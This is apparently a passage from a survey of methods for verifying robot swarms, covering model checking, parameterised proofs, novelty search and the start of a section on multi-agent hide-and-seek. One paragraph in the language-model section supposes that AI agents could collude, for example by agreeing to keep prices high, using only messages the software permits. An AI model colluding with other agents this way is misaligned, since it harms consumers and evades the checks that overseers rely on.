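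An engineer can read a counterexample step by step and ask whether real robots could do each thing in it, as Dixon and colleagues did with the robot that circled the board. The engineer can also replay it in a more detailed simulation, or change the model and see whether the failure still occurs. The failure of three robots on a 5×5 board occurred under all four movement rules and in both teams' models, so it is much more credible than the failure of two robots, which depended on the rule and the model. When a check passes, the engineer has no failing run to replay, so a detail missing from the model can easily go unnoticed.

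Even a failure that survives such changes can have a doubtful cause. Antuña and colleagues attribute the failures in their model to random turns that repeatedly come out the same unhelpful way. An ordinary model checker treats a random turn as a free choice, so it counts as possible a run in which a robot's turns go badly forever. The chase on the 5×5 board is better evidence against the algorithm because it needs no random turns.

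### Checking a swarm near a fire exit

A probabilistic model checker deals with chance better, because it calculates how likely a property is to hold. Dixon and her co-workers used one, called PRISM, on a swarm that gathers food. To avoid state explosion, they counted how many robots were searching, resting and so on, without recording which robot was doing what. For 40 robots with six possible activities, this reduces 6⁴⁰ combinations (about 10³¹) to 1.2 million. But such a model omits the robots' positions, so it could not have revealed the chase.

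Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, combined PRISM with two simulators and real robots. Their swarm of five robots works in a public cloakroom, where it finds the platforms that hold people's belongings and carries them to a delivery area. No robot may enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time may be in the amber zone around it. The researchers call their approach *corroborative* because each method is used to check the others.

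They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and ten in a detailed one that models friction, collisions and sensor noise. Each trial lasted 200 seconds. They built models for PRISM from averages of these data and wrote about 55 properties to check. One of them, A[G !"unsafe_red"], requires that no robot is ever in the red zone on any path. PRISM returned a counterexample in which a robot entered the zone at timestep 11.

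The swarm broke the rule in both simulators and in five trials with real robots, but the severity differed. A robot was in the red zone for 14 of the 200 seconds in the model built from the simple simulator, 46 in the detailed simulation and an average of 73 with real robots. More than one robot was in the amber zone for 11 seconds in the detailed simulation and 44 with real robots. The detailed simulator understated the danger even though it ran the same code as the robots. Abeywickrama and colleagues had expected some differences, because the robots wander at random and small inaccuracies add up over a trial. Five physical trials are too few to tell how much of the gap is due to chance.

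The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. The red zone covered about 11% of the floor and the robots could not recognise it, so some were bound to wander in. The researchers suggest marking the exit with a radio beacon. The PRISM models were built from the simulation data, so their results were almost bound to agree with the simulators, and only the physical robots provided an independent check. PRISM examined every run of these models, but the models contained only what the trials had recorded, and averaging tends to hide unusual trials.

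The formal work was more useful for a problem that is harder to see: *livelock*, in which every robot keeps moving but the group gets nothing done. The researchers added up the time the simulated robots spent on each activity and found that they spent more time avoiding one another than searching, picking up and dropping off, which could lead to livelock. The verification engineers also noticed that the simple simulator had no separate state for dropping off a load, and the designers added one.

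Because models differ from real robots, some researchers run the checks while the robots are operating. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) describes drones that formally check for possible collisions as they fly. They were tested in 140 outdoor flights, whereas most earlier work of this kind had stayed in simulation or indoor laboratories. These checks can prevent a crash that nobody foresaw, but an engineer cannot use them to predict before release what the group will do. Other researchers generate the robots' rules from the specification, a trend that *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes. Controllers built this way are correct by construction, but only with respect to the written specification.

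### What an assurance process asks for

The cloakroom's requirements came from *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by much the same team. It proposes a process for arguing that a swarm is safe enough to use. It points out that existing robot standards cover individual machines but not what a swarm does as a whole.

AERoS has six stages. Developers define the swarm's task, surroundings and hazards, then turn the hazards into measurable requirements for the whole swarm. They decide what data and test environments they need, design the robots' rules and verify the resulting behaviour. Finally, they test the assembled system in the place where it will be used, with a way to shut down every robot at once. They also keep a log of how they expect real behaviour to differ from the tests. Each stage produces part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that links every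 claim of safety to its evidence.

The process allows different methods of verification. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest simulation or physical tests for faulty wheels, because their physics is hard to model formally, and probabilistic model checking to check how long robots stand still. They had not yet taken an example through all six stages.

Writing requirements for a group is difficult even with a process to follow. One example in AERoS requires that fewer than 10% of the robots be stationary outside the delivery area at any time, where "stationary" means not having moved for more than ten seconds. Under this rule, four robots could be stationary there in a swarm of 50, but none could in the swarm of five that the team later tested. Another example allows less than one high-impact collision per day, and a rise of less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. That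 would be less than one extra collision in a thousand days, which no realistic amount of testing could detect.

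## Proving a property for any number of robots

Dixon and colleagues checked the alpha algorithm with at most three robots, and Antuña and colleagues could not finish a complete check with four. Neither result shows how thirty robots would behave. Engineers often cannot say in advance how many robots a swarm will have, because different jobs need different numbers and some robots break down. *Parameterised verification* tries to prove that a property holds for every number of agents.

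The engineer describes a single robot, called the *template*, and its environment. A template is a finite list of states, with the actions a robot can take in each state and the state that each action leads to. S(n) is the system made of n copies of the template in that environment. If a property φ refers to m robots, the parameterised model checking problem is to decide whether

S(n) satisfies φ for every n ≥ m.

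"No two robots are ever in the doorway together" refers to two robots, so m is 2. The copies are identical, so a proof for robots 1 and 2 covers every other pair.

Checking a property for a single number of robots, n, is ordinary model checking, which gives an answer if it has enough time and memory. Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no program can always determine whether a property holds for every n. Roughly, a group of simple machines can act as a computer's memory, with each machine storing one symbol, so a larger group gives the computer more memory. A program that could always determine whether a property holds for every n could therefore also determine whether any given computer program will ever stop, which no program can do.

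The general problem is unsolvable, so researchers restrict it. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) requires that the agents be identical and that, in each step, either one agent acts alone or all of them take the same action together. It also bans the phrase "at the next step" from properties, because that phrase makes it possible to count the agents, which is enough to make the problem unsolvable again.

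Horn and Sangnier (2020), in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, point out that some problems are easier to solve for every number of agents than for a fixed number, because the checker can add as many agents as a bad run needs.

### Recording only which states are occupied

Suppose each robot in a swarm has to cross a bridge once, so it is always in one of three states: waiting, crossing or finished. Ten robots have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states. The method in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) would record only which of the three states contain at least one robot. At least one state must be occupied, so there are 2³ − 1 = 7 possibilities, and the same seven describe a swarm of ten thousand robots.

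Most properties refer to particular robots, so the method models m robots exactly and applies this *counter abstraction* only to the rest. With one robot modelled exactly, the example has 3 × 7 = 21 abstract states.

The abstract model does not record how many robots are in a state, so it has to allow for different possibilities. If the only occupied state is "waiting" and a robot sets off, the model includes two outcomes. Either that was the last robot waiting and only "crossing" is now occupied, or others are still waiting and both states are occupied.

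Every run of a real swarm therefore has a matching run in the abstract model, found by recording which states are occupied at each step. If a property holds in every abstract run, it holds in every run of every real swarm, however large.

A failure in the abstract model doesn't prove that a real swarm would fail, because the model also contains runs that no real swarm could carry out. Suppose robot 1 must wait to cross until all the others have set off, and one of them sets off at every step. With nine others, robot 1 can cross after nine steps. But the abstract model allows a run that would need infinitely many robots, in which one sets off at every step and another is always still waiting, so robot 1 never crosses.

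A *cutoff* can settle such cases. It is a number of agents, c, such that checking systems of up to c agents settles the question for all larger ones. When the abstract check fails, Kouvaros and Lomuscio's program searches for a real system of c robots that can reproduce everything the abstract model allows the exact robots to do. It must also check that extra robots could not block an action that all the robots must take together. If it finds such a c, it runs ordinary model checking on each system size from m to c.

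The search for a cutoff may never end, because some swarms don't have one. Horn and Sangnier showed that a program can determine whether a cutoff exists when agents interact in pairs and the property to check is that all of them can reach a final state. But if one agent acts as a leader, the time needed can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

With counter abstraction, the number of abstract states does not depend on the size of the swarm, but it doubles with every state added to the template. An alpha robot on a 5×5 board has at least 200 states, which gives about 10⁶⁰ possible abstract states, although a checker only has to examine those that can occur.

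### The alpha algorithm at every size

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested their method on the alpha algorithm, using a 5×5 wrap-around board, a radio range of one square and a threshold α of 2. All the robots start on the same square and each picks a direction. The threshold seems to include the robot itself, because two robots are enough to keep each other connected in the reported failing run.

The property was that every robot *knows* it will be connected infinitely often. In this logic, a robot knows something if it is true in every situation that looks the same to that robot.

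The abstract model failed the check, so the program searched for a cutoff, a swarm size whose result also holds for every larger swarm. It took about nine minutes to establish that three robots is a cutoff, and another 15 seconds to find that the property fails for three. The property therefore fails for every swarm of three or more. Checking five robots directly took 197 seconds, and a check with seven ran out of time.

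The failing run is the chase that Dixon and colleagues had already found, in which two robots set off east and the third west. Kouvaros and Lomuscio knew of it and wanted to find out whether adding robots would prevent it. One can work out by hand that it does not, because any number of extra robots can drive east with the first two. The program confirmed the known failure and showed that it also occurs in larger swarms.

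However, this model has no collision avoidance, so any number of robots can share a square. If each square could hold only one, 18 robots on this board would always be connected. A robot is out of contact only when the eight squares around it are empty, and that leaves room for 17 robots in all. Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that their method needs a finite environment and so cannot handle collision avoidance. The failure probably still applies to real swarms, since the extra robots could drive side by side on open ground.

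The proof also does not show how often the swarm would fail. If 40 robots each pick one of four directions at random, the chance that 39 go one way and the other goes the opposite way is less than one in 10²¹. The swarm can also fail in other ways, and in Nembrini and Winfield's simulations about a third of the runs with 60 robots failed. An engineer deciding whether to use the algorithm would probably learn more from those simulations than from the proof.

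### Is there a size from which it always works?

A cutoff is a strong requirement because it has to work for a whole class of properties. Often an engineer only wants to know whether one property holds once the swarm is big enough. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, a second paper from 2015, Kouvaros and Lomuscio call a property emergent if there is a number t, the *emergence threshold*, such that S(n) satisfies the property for every n ≥ t. A property that holds for swarms of every size also counts as emergent under this definition, so the definition is more about whether a behaviour persists when the swarm's size changes than about whether it comes from interaction.

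Their procedure for this question always reaches an answer. It follows the runs of an abstract model and cuts each one off once further repeats of a loop could not affect the property, which leaves finitely many runs. It then calculates how many robots the most demanding of these runs needs. All swarms of at least that size behave alike with respect to the property, so checking a swarm of that size gives the answer for every larger one.

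Kouvaros and Lomuscio also applied the procedure to a simplified version of the Beta algorithm, Nembrini and Winfield's improvement on the alpha algorithm, again on a 5×5 board. They checked whether every robot knows that all the robots will eventually be connected to one another and stay connected forever. The procedure gave a threshold of 16. They conclude that the property fails for 16 robots and for every larger swarm, so a stable cluster is not an emergent property of Beta.

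This would be a new finding about Beta, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers had not yet implemented the procedure, and they state what a model checker would return for 16 robots without reporting a run. They also set Beta's threshold to zero. As they describe the rule, a robot that has lost contact with another turns back when fewer neighbours than the threshold can still detect the lost robot. No count is below zero, so robots would never turn back unless the full model treats the threshold differently. The property is also very strict, since a single brief break at any later time violates it.

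### Ants, food and probabilities

Many swarm algorithms depend on chance, so a useful property specifies a probability and a deadline. In *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2018), Lomuscio and Pirovano observe that in a large enough swarm, almost every action available to some robot at a given moment will be taken by at least one robot. Their abstract model assumes that all of these actions happen. The property is emergent if the probability of success in this model is above the required level, and not emergent if it is below. If the two are equal, the answer depends on the smallest system.

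They tested this on an ant-inspired algorithm meant for jobs such as cleaning or surveillance. Each agent adds one to a number stored on its cell, then moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest number, breaking ties at random. All the agents start in one corner of a wrap-around grid. The table shows how many agents the program found sufficient to visit every cell within the shortest deadline that a large swarm can meet.

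| Required probability | 3×3 grid, two moves | 5×5 grid, four moves |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 | 70 |
| 50% | 20 | 85 |
| 75% | 26 | 105 |
| 95% | 38 | 145 |
| 99% | 51 | 183 |

These deadlines equal the time an agent needs to walk to the farthest cell. The calculations took about two seconds for the smaller grid and 81 seconds for the larger one. On a 10×10 grid, the program confirmed in about four seconds that the property was emergent, but ran out of time before finding a threshold.

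The thresholds are safe but can be far too high. On the 3×3 grid there are eight equally likely routes of two moves, and the method requires enough agents for at least one to take each route. But two routes lead to each of the farthest cells, so the swarm can reach every cell without using all eight. With 24 agents, the chance of missing any particular cell is about 0.1%. There are eight cells to reach, so the chance of missing at least one is below 1%. This means 24 agents are enough, while the program's threshold is 51.

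Lomuscio and Pirovano later combined probabilities with counter abstraction. Their 2019 paper, *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, studies robots that search for food and carry it to a nest. It proves that, however many robots there are, the chance of delivering two units of food within six time steps is at most 50%. The bound holds even for a thousand robots because only one robot acts in each time step of the model, so the whole swarm shares six actions. Real robots all move at once, so the bound is little help in predicting how fast they would work.

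### Voting robots and faulty robots

Robots in some swarms must agree on something, such as which of two sites to use. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2016), in *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, checked an algorithm in which robots repeatedly adopt the majority opinion among 25 neighbours. Site A is twice as good as site B, and robots that favour A spend twice as long in the nest promoting it. Because a majority depends on proportions, the abstract model records roughly what share of the robots is in each state, rather than only which states are occupied.

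The program took about five seconds to confirm that the swarm always comes to agree on A. But the proof covers only swarms much larger than 25 and assumes that each round of voting produces the average result, so it leaves out the unlucky runs that a tester would most want to find. The result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of the model, which allows any initial split of opinion. If nearly all the robots initially favour B, almost every group of 25 has a majority for B. A should then disappear after a round or two, so the result probably holds only for some initial splits.

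None of these voting robots was faulty. In *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), Kouvaros and Lomuscio returned to the alpha algorithm to study faults. They added a second template for robots that may get stuck in one direction, turn the wrong way, miscount their neighbours or fail to change mode. The model starts by assigning roles in a fixed ratio, such as one faulty robot for every three working ones, because a failure in a run with more faulty robots than that would not show whether the swarm tolerates the chosen ratio.

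When a quarter of the robots were faulty, the working robots always regained contact, whatever the size of the swarm, but when a third were faulty, some working robots could lose contact forever. The researchers conclude that the algorithm tolerates any share of faulty robots below 33%, but they did not test shares between a quarter and a third, such as 30%.

This success seems to contradict their earlier proof that the algorithm fails in every swarm of three or more robots, even without faults. The results probably differ because the later study starts with at least one robot heading in each of the four directions, which rules out the run in which all but one drive east. An engineer who read only the later paper could easily overestimate the algorithm.

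### Working backwards from a failure

*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) presents a way to check safety without cutoffs or counter abstraction. The method describes the bad outcome with a formula that doesn't specify the number of robots, such as "there is a robot at the target". A program then works backwards, finding the situations that could lead to the bad outcome in one step, then the situations that could lead to those, and so on. At each stage it uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. If the search reaches a possible starting situation, the system is unsafe. If it runs out of new situations first, the system is safe for any number of agents.

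How reliable the verdicts are depends on the rules for the agents' actions. In what Felli and colleagues call interleaved systems, a rule can require that some agent is in a given state, but not that all of them are. Every failure found in such a system is real, and the search will eventually find a failure if there is one. If the system is safe, the search may run forever, although the researchers give a condition under which it always stops. In concurrent systems, the rules can refer to all the agents at once. A "safe" verdict is still reliable, but a reported failure may be spurious because the search can lose track of some agents.

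In one example, an unknown number of robots attack a position by one of two paths, and a cannon can either block one path at a time with a pulse or fire at robots on the way. The program took 2.7 seconds to find a successful attack, in which the cannon blocks path B, the robots enter path A, and the cannon moves its pulse to A too late to stop them from reaching the target. The cannon never fires in this run, so the result shows only that a badly played defence can fail.

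The other example is a railway tunnel with traffic lights and any number of trains. The program proved in 6.7 seconds that two trains can never be in the tunnel at once. With four kinds of ordinary train instead of one, it took 58 seconds, and it could not handle six. An unlimited number of identical agents was easier to handle than a handful of different types. The method also covers only properties of the form "this never happens", so it could not check whether a robot always regains contact.

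The proofs in these studies mostly confirmed what researchers already believed. The alpha failure was known, the ants and the voting robots behaved as their designers intended, and Felli and colleagues built the cannon and tunnel examples to demonstrate their tool. The results for Beta and for faulty robots went beyond that, but both depend heavily on how the researchers set up the model.

### Neural networks and language models

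In these proofs, each robot has only a few possible states. Robots controlled by neural networks don't meet this condition because the networks calculate with real numbers. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024) explain in a workshop paper that most parameterised methods reduce the problem to a finite set of states, whereas methods for neural agents turn it into a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The methods for neural agents check properties over a limited number of steps.

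The same three researchers have begun to combine the two approaches. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) covers systems with any number of identical agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network but choose their actions by ordinary program rules. The researchers study both whether a property with a time limit holds for every number of agents and whether it holds from some number onwards.

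*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) presents a method for verifying groups of neural agents that have memory and act in an uncertain environment. Earlier methods had at least two of four limitations: they covered only one agent, a limited time, a fully predictable environment or agents without memory. The new method removes several of these limitations. It requires that the whole system can be described by linear pieces, as many common networks can, and it verifies only a given group of agents, not groups of every size.

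Proofs of this kind are much further out of reach for language-model agents. An agent's behaviour depends on the text it has read, and a history of only 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible values. Counter abstraction would have to consider every set of such histories. The agents in a group also tend to differ in their instructions, tools and memories, so there may be no shared template to copy. This is one reason researchers who want to predict the behaviour of large groups of language models start by measuring a single model.

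Engineers may still be able to verify the software around the models. The lights keep the tunnel safe whatever order the trains arrive in. Similarly, an engineer could assume that each language model might send any message the software permits, and try to prove that no two models can ever edit the same file at once, however many are running. The proof would still hold if the models changed, as long as the software enforced the rules. But it could not rule out failures that consist entirely of permitted messages, such as agents agreeing to keep prices high.

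## Listing what a robot swarm can do: novelty search

*Novelty search* is an evolutionary search that rewards a candidate simply for being unlike earlier ones. Nobody has to describe the failure beforehand, as they must for attackers, model checkers and proofs. In swarm robotics, the candidates are usually *controllers*, the rules that turn a robot's sensor readings into movement.

Lehman and Stanley (2011) proposed novelty search in *Abandoning Objectives* for a different purpose: solving problems where scoring progress toward the goal steers the search away from a solution. For example, a robot that always moves closer to the exit of a maze can end up in a dead end beside it. In their maze and walking tasks, searching for novelty alone did considerably better than searching for the goal.

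### Scoring a run by how unusual it is

The program runs a controller in simulation and summarises what the group did as a *behaviour vector*, a short list of numbers. It then compares this vector with an archive of vectors from earlier runs. The novelty of a vector x is its mean distance from its k nearest neighbours in the archive:

novelty(x) = [d(x, b₁) + d(x, b₂) + … + d(x, bₖ)] / k

Here b₁ to bₖ are the neighbours and d is usually the ordinary straight-line distance.

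Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for how fast the group rotates and one for how spread out it is. The archive holds (0,0), (1,0) and (0,3), and k is 2. A new run at (0,1) is 1 away from (0,0) and about 1.41 away from (1,0), so its novelty is about 1.21. A run at (4,4) is about 4.12 away from (0,3) and 5 away from (1,0), so its novelty is about 4.56. The program is therefore more likely to breed from the controller behind the second run, using crossover and mutation as Kidney and Denzinger did.

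Once (4,4) is in the archive, controllers that repeat it score lower. The next one has neighbours at distances of 0 and 4.12, so it scores 2.06, and the one after that scores zero. This keeps the search from settling on one behaviour. But a high score only means that a run was unusual. The robots may have done something dangerous, or just wandered about in a way that the archive did not yet contain.

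### Five robots and one charger

*Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (Gomes, Urbano and Christensen, 2013) tested the method as a way to solve tasks. In the harder of its two tasks, five simulated robots share a charging station that holds one robot at a time. A full battery lasts 100 seconds at top speed and 200 seconds at a standstill. Each run lasts 250 seconds, so every robot has to recharge at least once to survive.

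The researchers first tried a conventional evolutionary search. It scored controllers 90% on the share of robots still alive at the end and 10% on the robots' average energy. In 10 of 30 attempts the search came close to the maximum score, but in another 10 it never found a controller that reliably kept even one robot alive. In some of the low-scoring attempts, the robots learned to stay almost still, which saved energy and raised the score slightly but made them less likely to find the charger. In others, the first robot to find the charger stayed there until the end while the rest ran out of power.

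Novelty search avoided both traps and consistently found controllers with which four or five robots survived. Its behaviour vector contained the number of survivors and the average energy of the robots still alive. These two numbers are closely related to the conventional score, so the researchers had still built a good deal of information about what mattered into the search.

### Thirty robots with one bit of information each

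In *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors given Limited Robot Capabilities* (2016), Brown, Turner and colleagues removed the task because they wanted to list everything a swarm could do with a given set of sensors, memory and motors.

They chose a very simple robot, with two wheels, no memory and one sensor that detects whether another robot is straight ahead. Its controller amounts to four numbers, which are the speeds of the left and right wheels when it sees another robot and when it does not. In each run, 30 simulated robots used the same controller in a walled square 50 robot widths across. The behaviour vector had five features, averaged over the last 100 time steps:

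| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Average speed | How fast the robots move |
| Scatter | The mean squared distance of the robots from the centre of the group |
| Radial variance | How much the robots' distances from the centre differ |
| Angular momentum | How fast the robots circle the centre, giving more weight to those farther out |
| Group rotation | The same, without the extra weight |

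After 100 generations of 100 controllers, the archive held 8,020 runs, far too many to watch. Brown and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the five-number vectors on a flat map, with similar runs close together. They then used k-medoids to divide the map into k groups and pick the most central run of each as its representative. Nobody knew how many behaviours there were, so the researchers tried every k from 2 to 10 and watched the representatives.

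Brown and colleagues recognised six kinds of behaviour. In *cyclic pursuit*, the robots form an evenly spaced, rotating circle. In *aggregation*, they gather in a cluster; in *dispersal*, they spread out; and in *wall following*, they slide along the edge of the square. In *milling*, they chase one another around without forming a proper circle. In the sixth kind, each robot circles by itself, so the researchers did not count it as emergent.

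They believed wall following, dispersal and milling were new for robots this simple, and found milling the most remarkable. Ants and fish mill too. These robots did it with a single bit of information, whereas a well-known model of animal groups assumes that each animal can sense its neighbours' positions and velocities.

Earlier researchers trying to evolve aggregation had already found that their search could get stuck on cyclic pursuit. An engineer who adjusts the four wheel speeds to make robots gather could therefore end up with robots that circle forever, and it would help to know this in advance.

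The list also depended on how the researchers sorted the archive. Another clustering method returned many variations of cyclic pursuit and no milling from the same runs. A behaviour can therefore be in the archive but missing from the list that a person reviews.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between behaviours are subjective. Someone could argue, for example, that wall following is just circling on a path too large for the room. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, go further and argue that emergence itself depends on what the observer perceives and already knows. The number of behaviours on such a list therefore depends partly on who made it.

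### What a behaviour vector leaves out

Novelty search can distinguish runs only if their vectors differ. Suppose 29 of Brown and colleagues' robots gather in a tight cluster and the other is stranded 20 robot widths away. By their formula, the stranded robot raises scatter by only about 0.01, whereas a swarm spread evenly over the square scores about 0.33. Radial variance also rises by about 0.01. The program would treat this run as almost identical to a perfect cluster, even though leaving a member behind was one of the faults Jung and colleagues found in drone swarms.

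Gomes and colleagues call this problem *conflation*. They tried two vectors on their easier task, which was to make seven scattered robots gather in one place, and each vector left out differences that the other captured. One recorded the robots' average distance from their centre every five seconds, and the search using it found robots that went to the walls before gathering. The other recorded the number of separate clusters, and the search using it found robots that followed one another until they formed a single moving line.

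Adding features to the vector can hurt novelty search, which did significantly worse in the charging task when the researchers included the robots' average speed and distance from the charger. It is easier to vary the robots' speed than to keep them alive, so the search spent most of its time on swarms in which at most one robot survived.

But because the shorter vector left out speed, the search less often found a strategy in which the robots wait near the charger, almost motionless, until they need power. Gomes and colleagues considered this strategy one of the most interesting solutions.

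They solved the problem by rewarding task performance as well as novelty. In one version, novelty made up 75% of the score and task performance 25%. In another, controllers could earn points for novelty only if they performed above a steadily rising standard. Both versions reached high scores even with the longer vector. Quality-diversity search, which looks for many different solutions that are each the best of their kind, also combines novelty and performance. Rewarding both works well for an engineer who knows what the swarm should achieve, but it is less useful for finding failures, because it steers the search away from swarms that perform badly.

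### Asking people which runs look alike

Another option is to learn the features. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* trained a neural network to reduce an image of the robots' paths to five numbers. The network learned from the images and from a person's judgements of which behaviours were similar. In simulations of two kinds of robot, this method found a richer set of behaviours than earlier methods did.

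In *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023) simulated swarms of 24 robots in which some robots used one controller and the rest used another. Such mixtures can also arise by accident, for example when a software update has reached only half of a fleet. Nine numbers describe each swarm: four wheel speeds for each controller, and the share of robots that use the first one. The researchers allowed 21 settings for each speed and five for the share, which gives about 189 billion possible swarms.

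The researchers found 23 behaviours across all their experiments, 18 of them new for robots this simple. In one, which they called "containment", robots of one type try to spread out and robots of the other type fence them in. In "snake", a line of robots chases one or more robots of the other type. Many of the behaviours were two known ones side by side, but the researchers thought an engineer would probably not have guessed some of the others.

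Novelty search by itself did no better than random sampling when the best results of each were compared. The researchers ran 5,000 swarms in each search, divided them into 20 clusters and counted the distinct behaviours among the clusters' representatives. The best version used Brown and colleagues' hand-made features and averaged 8.7 distinct behaviours, while the features learned in the earlier study reached 8.0 at best. With the same clustering, the best result for 5,000 randomly chosen swarms was also 8.7.

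Mattson and colleagues suggest that the search kept selecting runs whose features were new but whose behaviour looked incoherent to a person. This was worst with features from a network trained to classify ordinary images. With one version of these features, 72% of the representatives from novelty search showed only random movement, compared with 27% of those from random sampling.

The researchers then added a person to the search. After each of 50 generations, the program showed the person the three most novel runs, and the person saved any that looked interesting and distinct. This method found 16.7 behaviours on average, which was 91% more than the best automatic search, 28% more than an older method in which a person chooses which swarms to breed from, and 39% more than a person found by looking at 150 random runs.

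The comparison with random runs is the fairest of these because the person saw 150 runs in both cases, whereas the automatic searches produced only 20 representatives. A person looking at 150 random runs found about 12 behaviours, so around two fifths of the advantage over automatic search came from having someone look at more runs, and the rest came from choosing those runs by their novelty. The researchers viewed the runs themselves, and they note that they have not tested the method with anyone else.

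The list of 23 behaviours is probably incomplete. The automatic trials returned 2,160 representatives, and only one of them showed some robots patrolling the edge while the others stayed in the middle. That example came from random sampling. Since the trials nearly missed this behaviour, they may well have missed others.

Having an AI model look at the runs would be cheaper, but the model might not pick out what a person would. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar substitution in Picbreeder, a project in which users evolved images by selecting the ones they liked. When vision-language models made the selections, the resulting images clearly differed from those people had produced. The experiment didn't involve swarms, but it is a reason to compare a model's choices with a person's before relying on the model.

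### Which behaviours survive on real robots

All of these lists came from simulators. In *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) tried the discovered behaviours on eight small wheeled robots costing about $80 each.

The researchers began with a controller for cyclic pursuit that already worked in simulation. On the real robots, collisions were the biggest obstacle. When one robot's body hit another's wheel, the collision could stop some of the robots and cause a pile-up. The original sensor also failed to detect another robot half the time at 25 centimetres. They fitted bump shields and better sensors, limited the robots to less than half their top speed and adjusted the friction in the simulator to match what they saw.

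They then trained a neural network on 6,000 videos of randomly chosen swarms, without human labels, and used its output as the behaviour vector. Each search returned ten representatives. Dispersal never appeared in three searches with Brown and colleagues' five hand-made features, but it appeared twice per search on average with the learned features. Someone using only the hand-made features could easily have concluded that these robots could not disperse.

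The two kinds of search together found 30 controllers that produced a recognisable group behaviour. On the real robots, 20 of them produced the same behaviour at the first attempt and 27 did so within three attempts. When the researchers repeated the search with a largely uncorrected simulator, they found 18 such controllers. Four of these worked on the real robots at the first attempt, and five worked within three attempts.

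The uncorrected simulator also produced milling and wall following, two of the three behaviours that Brown and colleagues had added to the list, but the real robots could do neither. Milling led to head-on collisions, and friction stopped the robots from sliding along the walls. Brown and colleagues had also simulated a world without friction, and they had warned that wall following depended on the lack of friction.

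This kind of test can remove false entries from a list, but it is poor at finding missing ones because it tries only the behaviours that the simulator has already produced. The list can omit behaviours like the pile-ups, which were collective, unintended and serious enough to require new hardware. The researchers found those by running the robots.

### Will the chosen controller fail?

Engineers will have chosen one controller by the time a swarm is ready for release. An archive of 8,020 others can help them identify behaviours to rule out in the specification, but it provides little evidence of how often the chosen controller will fail. The proportion of archived controllers that show a behaviour is not a reliable estimate of this either, because the search selects for unusual behaviour.

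Even the entry for the chosen controller can hide failures. Gomes and colleagues ran each controller ten times from different starting positions and averaged the ten vectors. If the robots gathered in nine runs and split up in one, the average would still look much like the vector from a successful run.

*Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (Vega, Mattson and colleagues, 2025) starts with one controller and examines when it works reliably. The researchers vary the number of robots, their speed and turning rate, and the range and width of their sensors. They run each combination several times and colour a chart by how often the desired behaviour appears, much as a phase diagram shows when water is ice, liquid or steam. One of their two examples is milling, the rotating circle that Brown and colleagues call cyclic pursuit. Preliminary tests on real robots broadly agreed with the charts.

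*Indirect Swarm Control* (2023) used simulations to predict that robots whose sensors covered an angle of 12 degrees would need a team of at least nine to form a well-shaped circle. Tests with 4 to 11 real robots confirmed this. A team of nine could therefore lose its formation if one robot's battery went flat. The simulations also predicted that the circle would break into smaller groups at 31 robots, far more than were used in the real tests. *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2024) notes that researchers have not yet fully worked out the conditions that produce the circle, even with a controller this simple.

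Each of these charts shows only two parameters at a time, and Vega and colleagues choose which two partly from experience. Each chart also tracks only one named behaviour, so where the circle fails to form, an engineer can see that it failed but not whether the robots scattered harmlessly or jammed in a doorway.

Novelty search could help fill that gap, because its formula works whatever the program varies between runs. An engineer could keep the chosen controller fixed and let the search change the starting positions, the number of robots or which of them break down. Jung and colleagues' drone tests worked in much the same way. A computer counted crashes and delays in those tests, but an engineer looking for other kinds of failure would still have to watch the unusual runs.

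## Finding the weaknesses of trained teams: simulated football and hide-and-seek

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment and learn by trial and error which actions earn them reward. The weights of a neural network store what they learn, so an engineer cannot read a team's tactics in its code and has to find its weaknesses by making it play.

### Six stages of hide-and-seek

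In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. They wanted to see how complex the agents' behaviour would become, not to test for failures. At each step, the hiders earned a point if they were all out of the seekers' sight and lost a point otherwise. The seekers' score was the reverse, and neither team earned points for touching objects. The arena contained walls, boxes and two ramps, and agents could move the boxes and ramps or lock them in place. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40% of each game while the hiders prepared.

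Each team's new strategy gave the other a reason to find an answer:

| Games played (approximate) | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers push a ramp against the shelter and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the arena |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
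| Later still | Hiders lock every box before they build |

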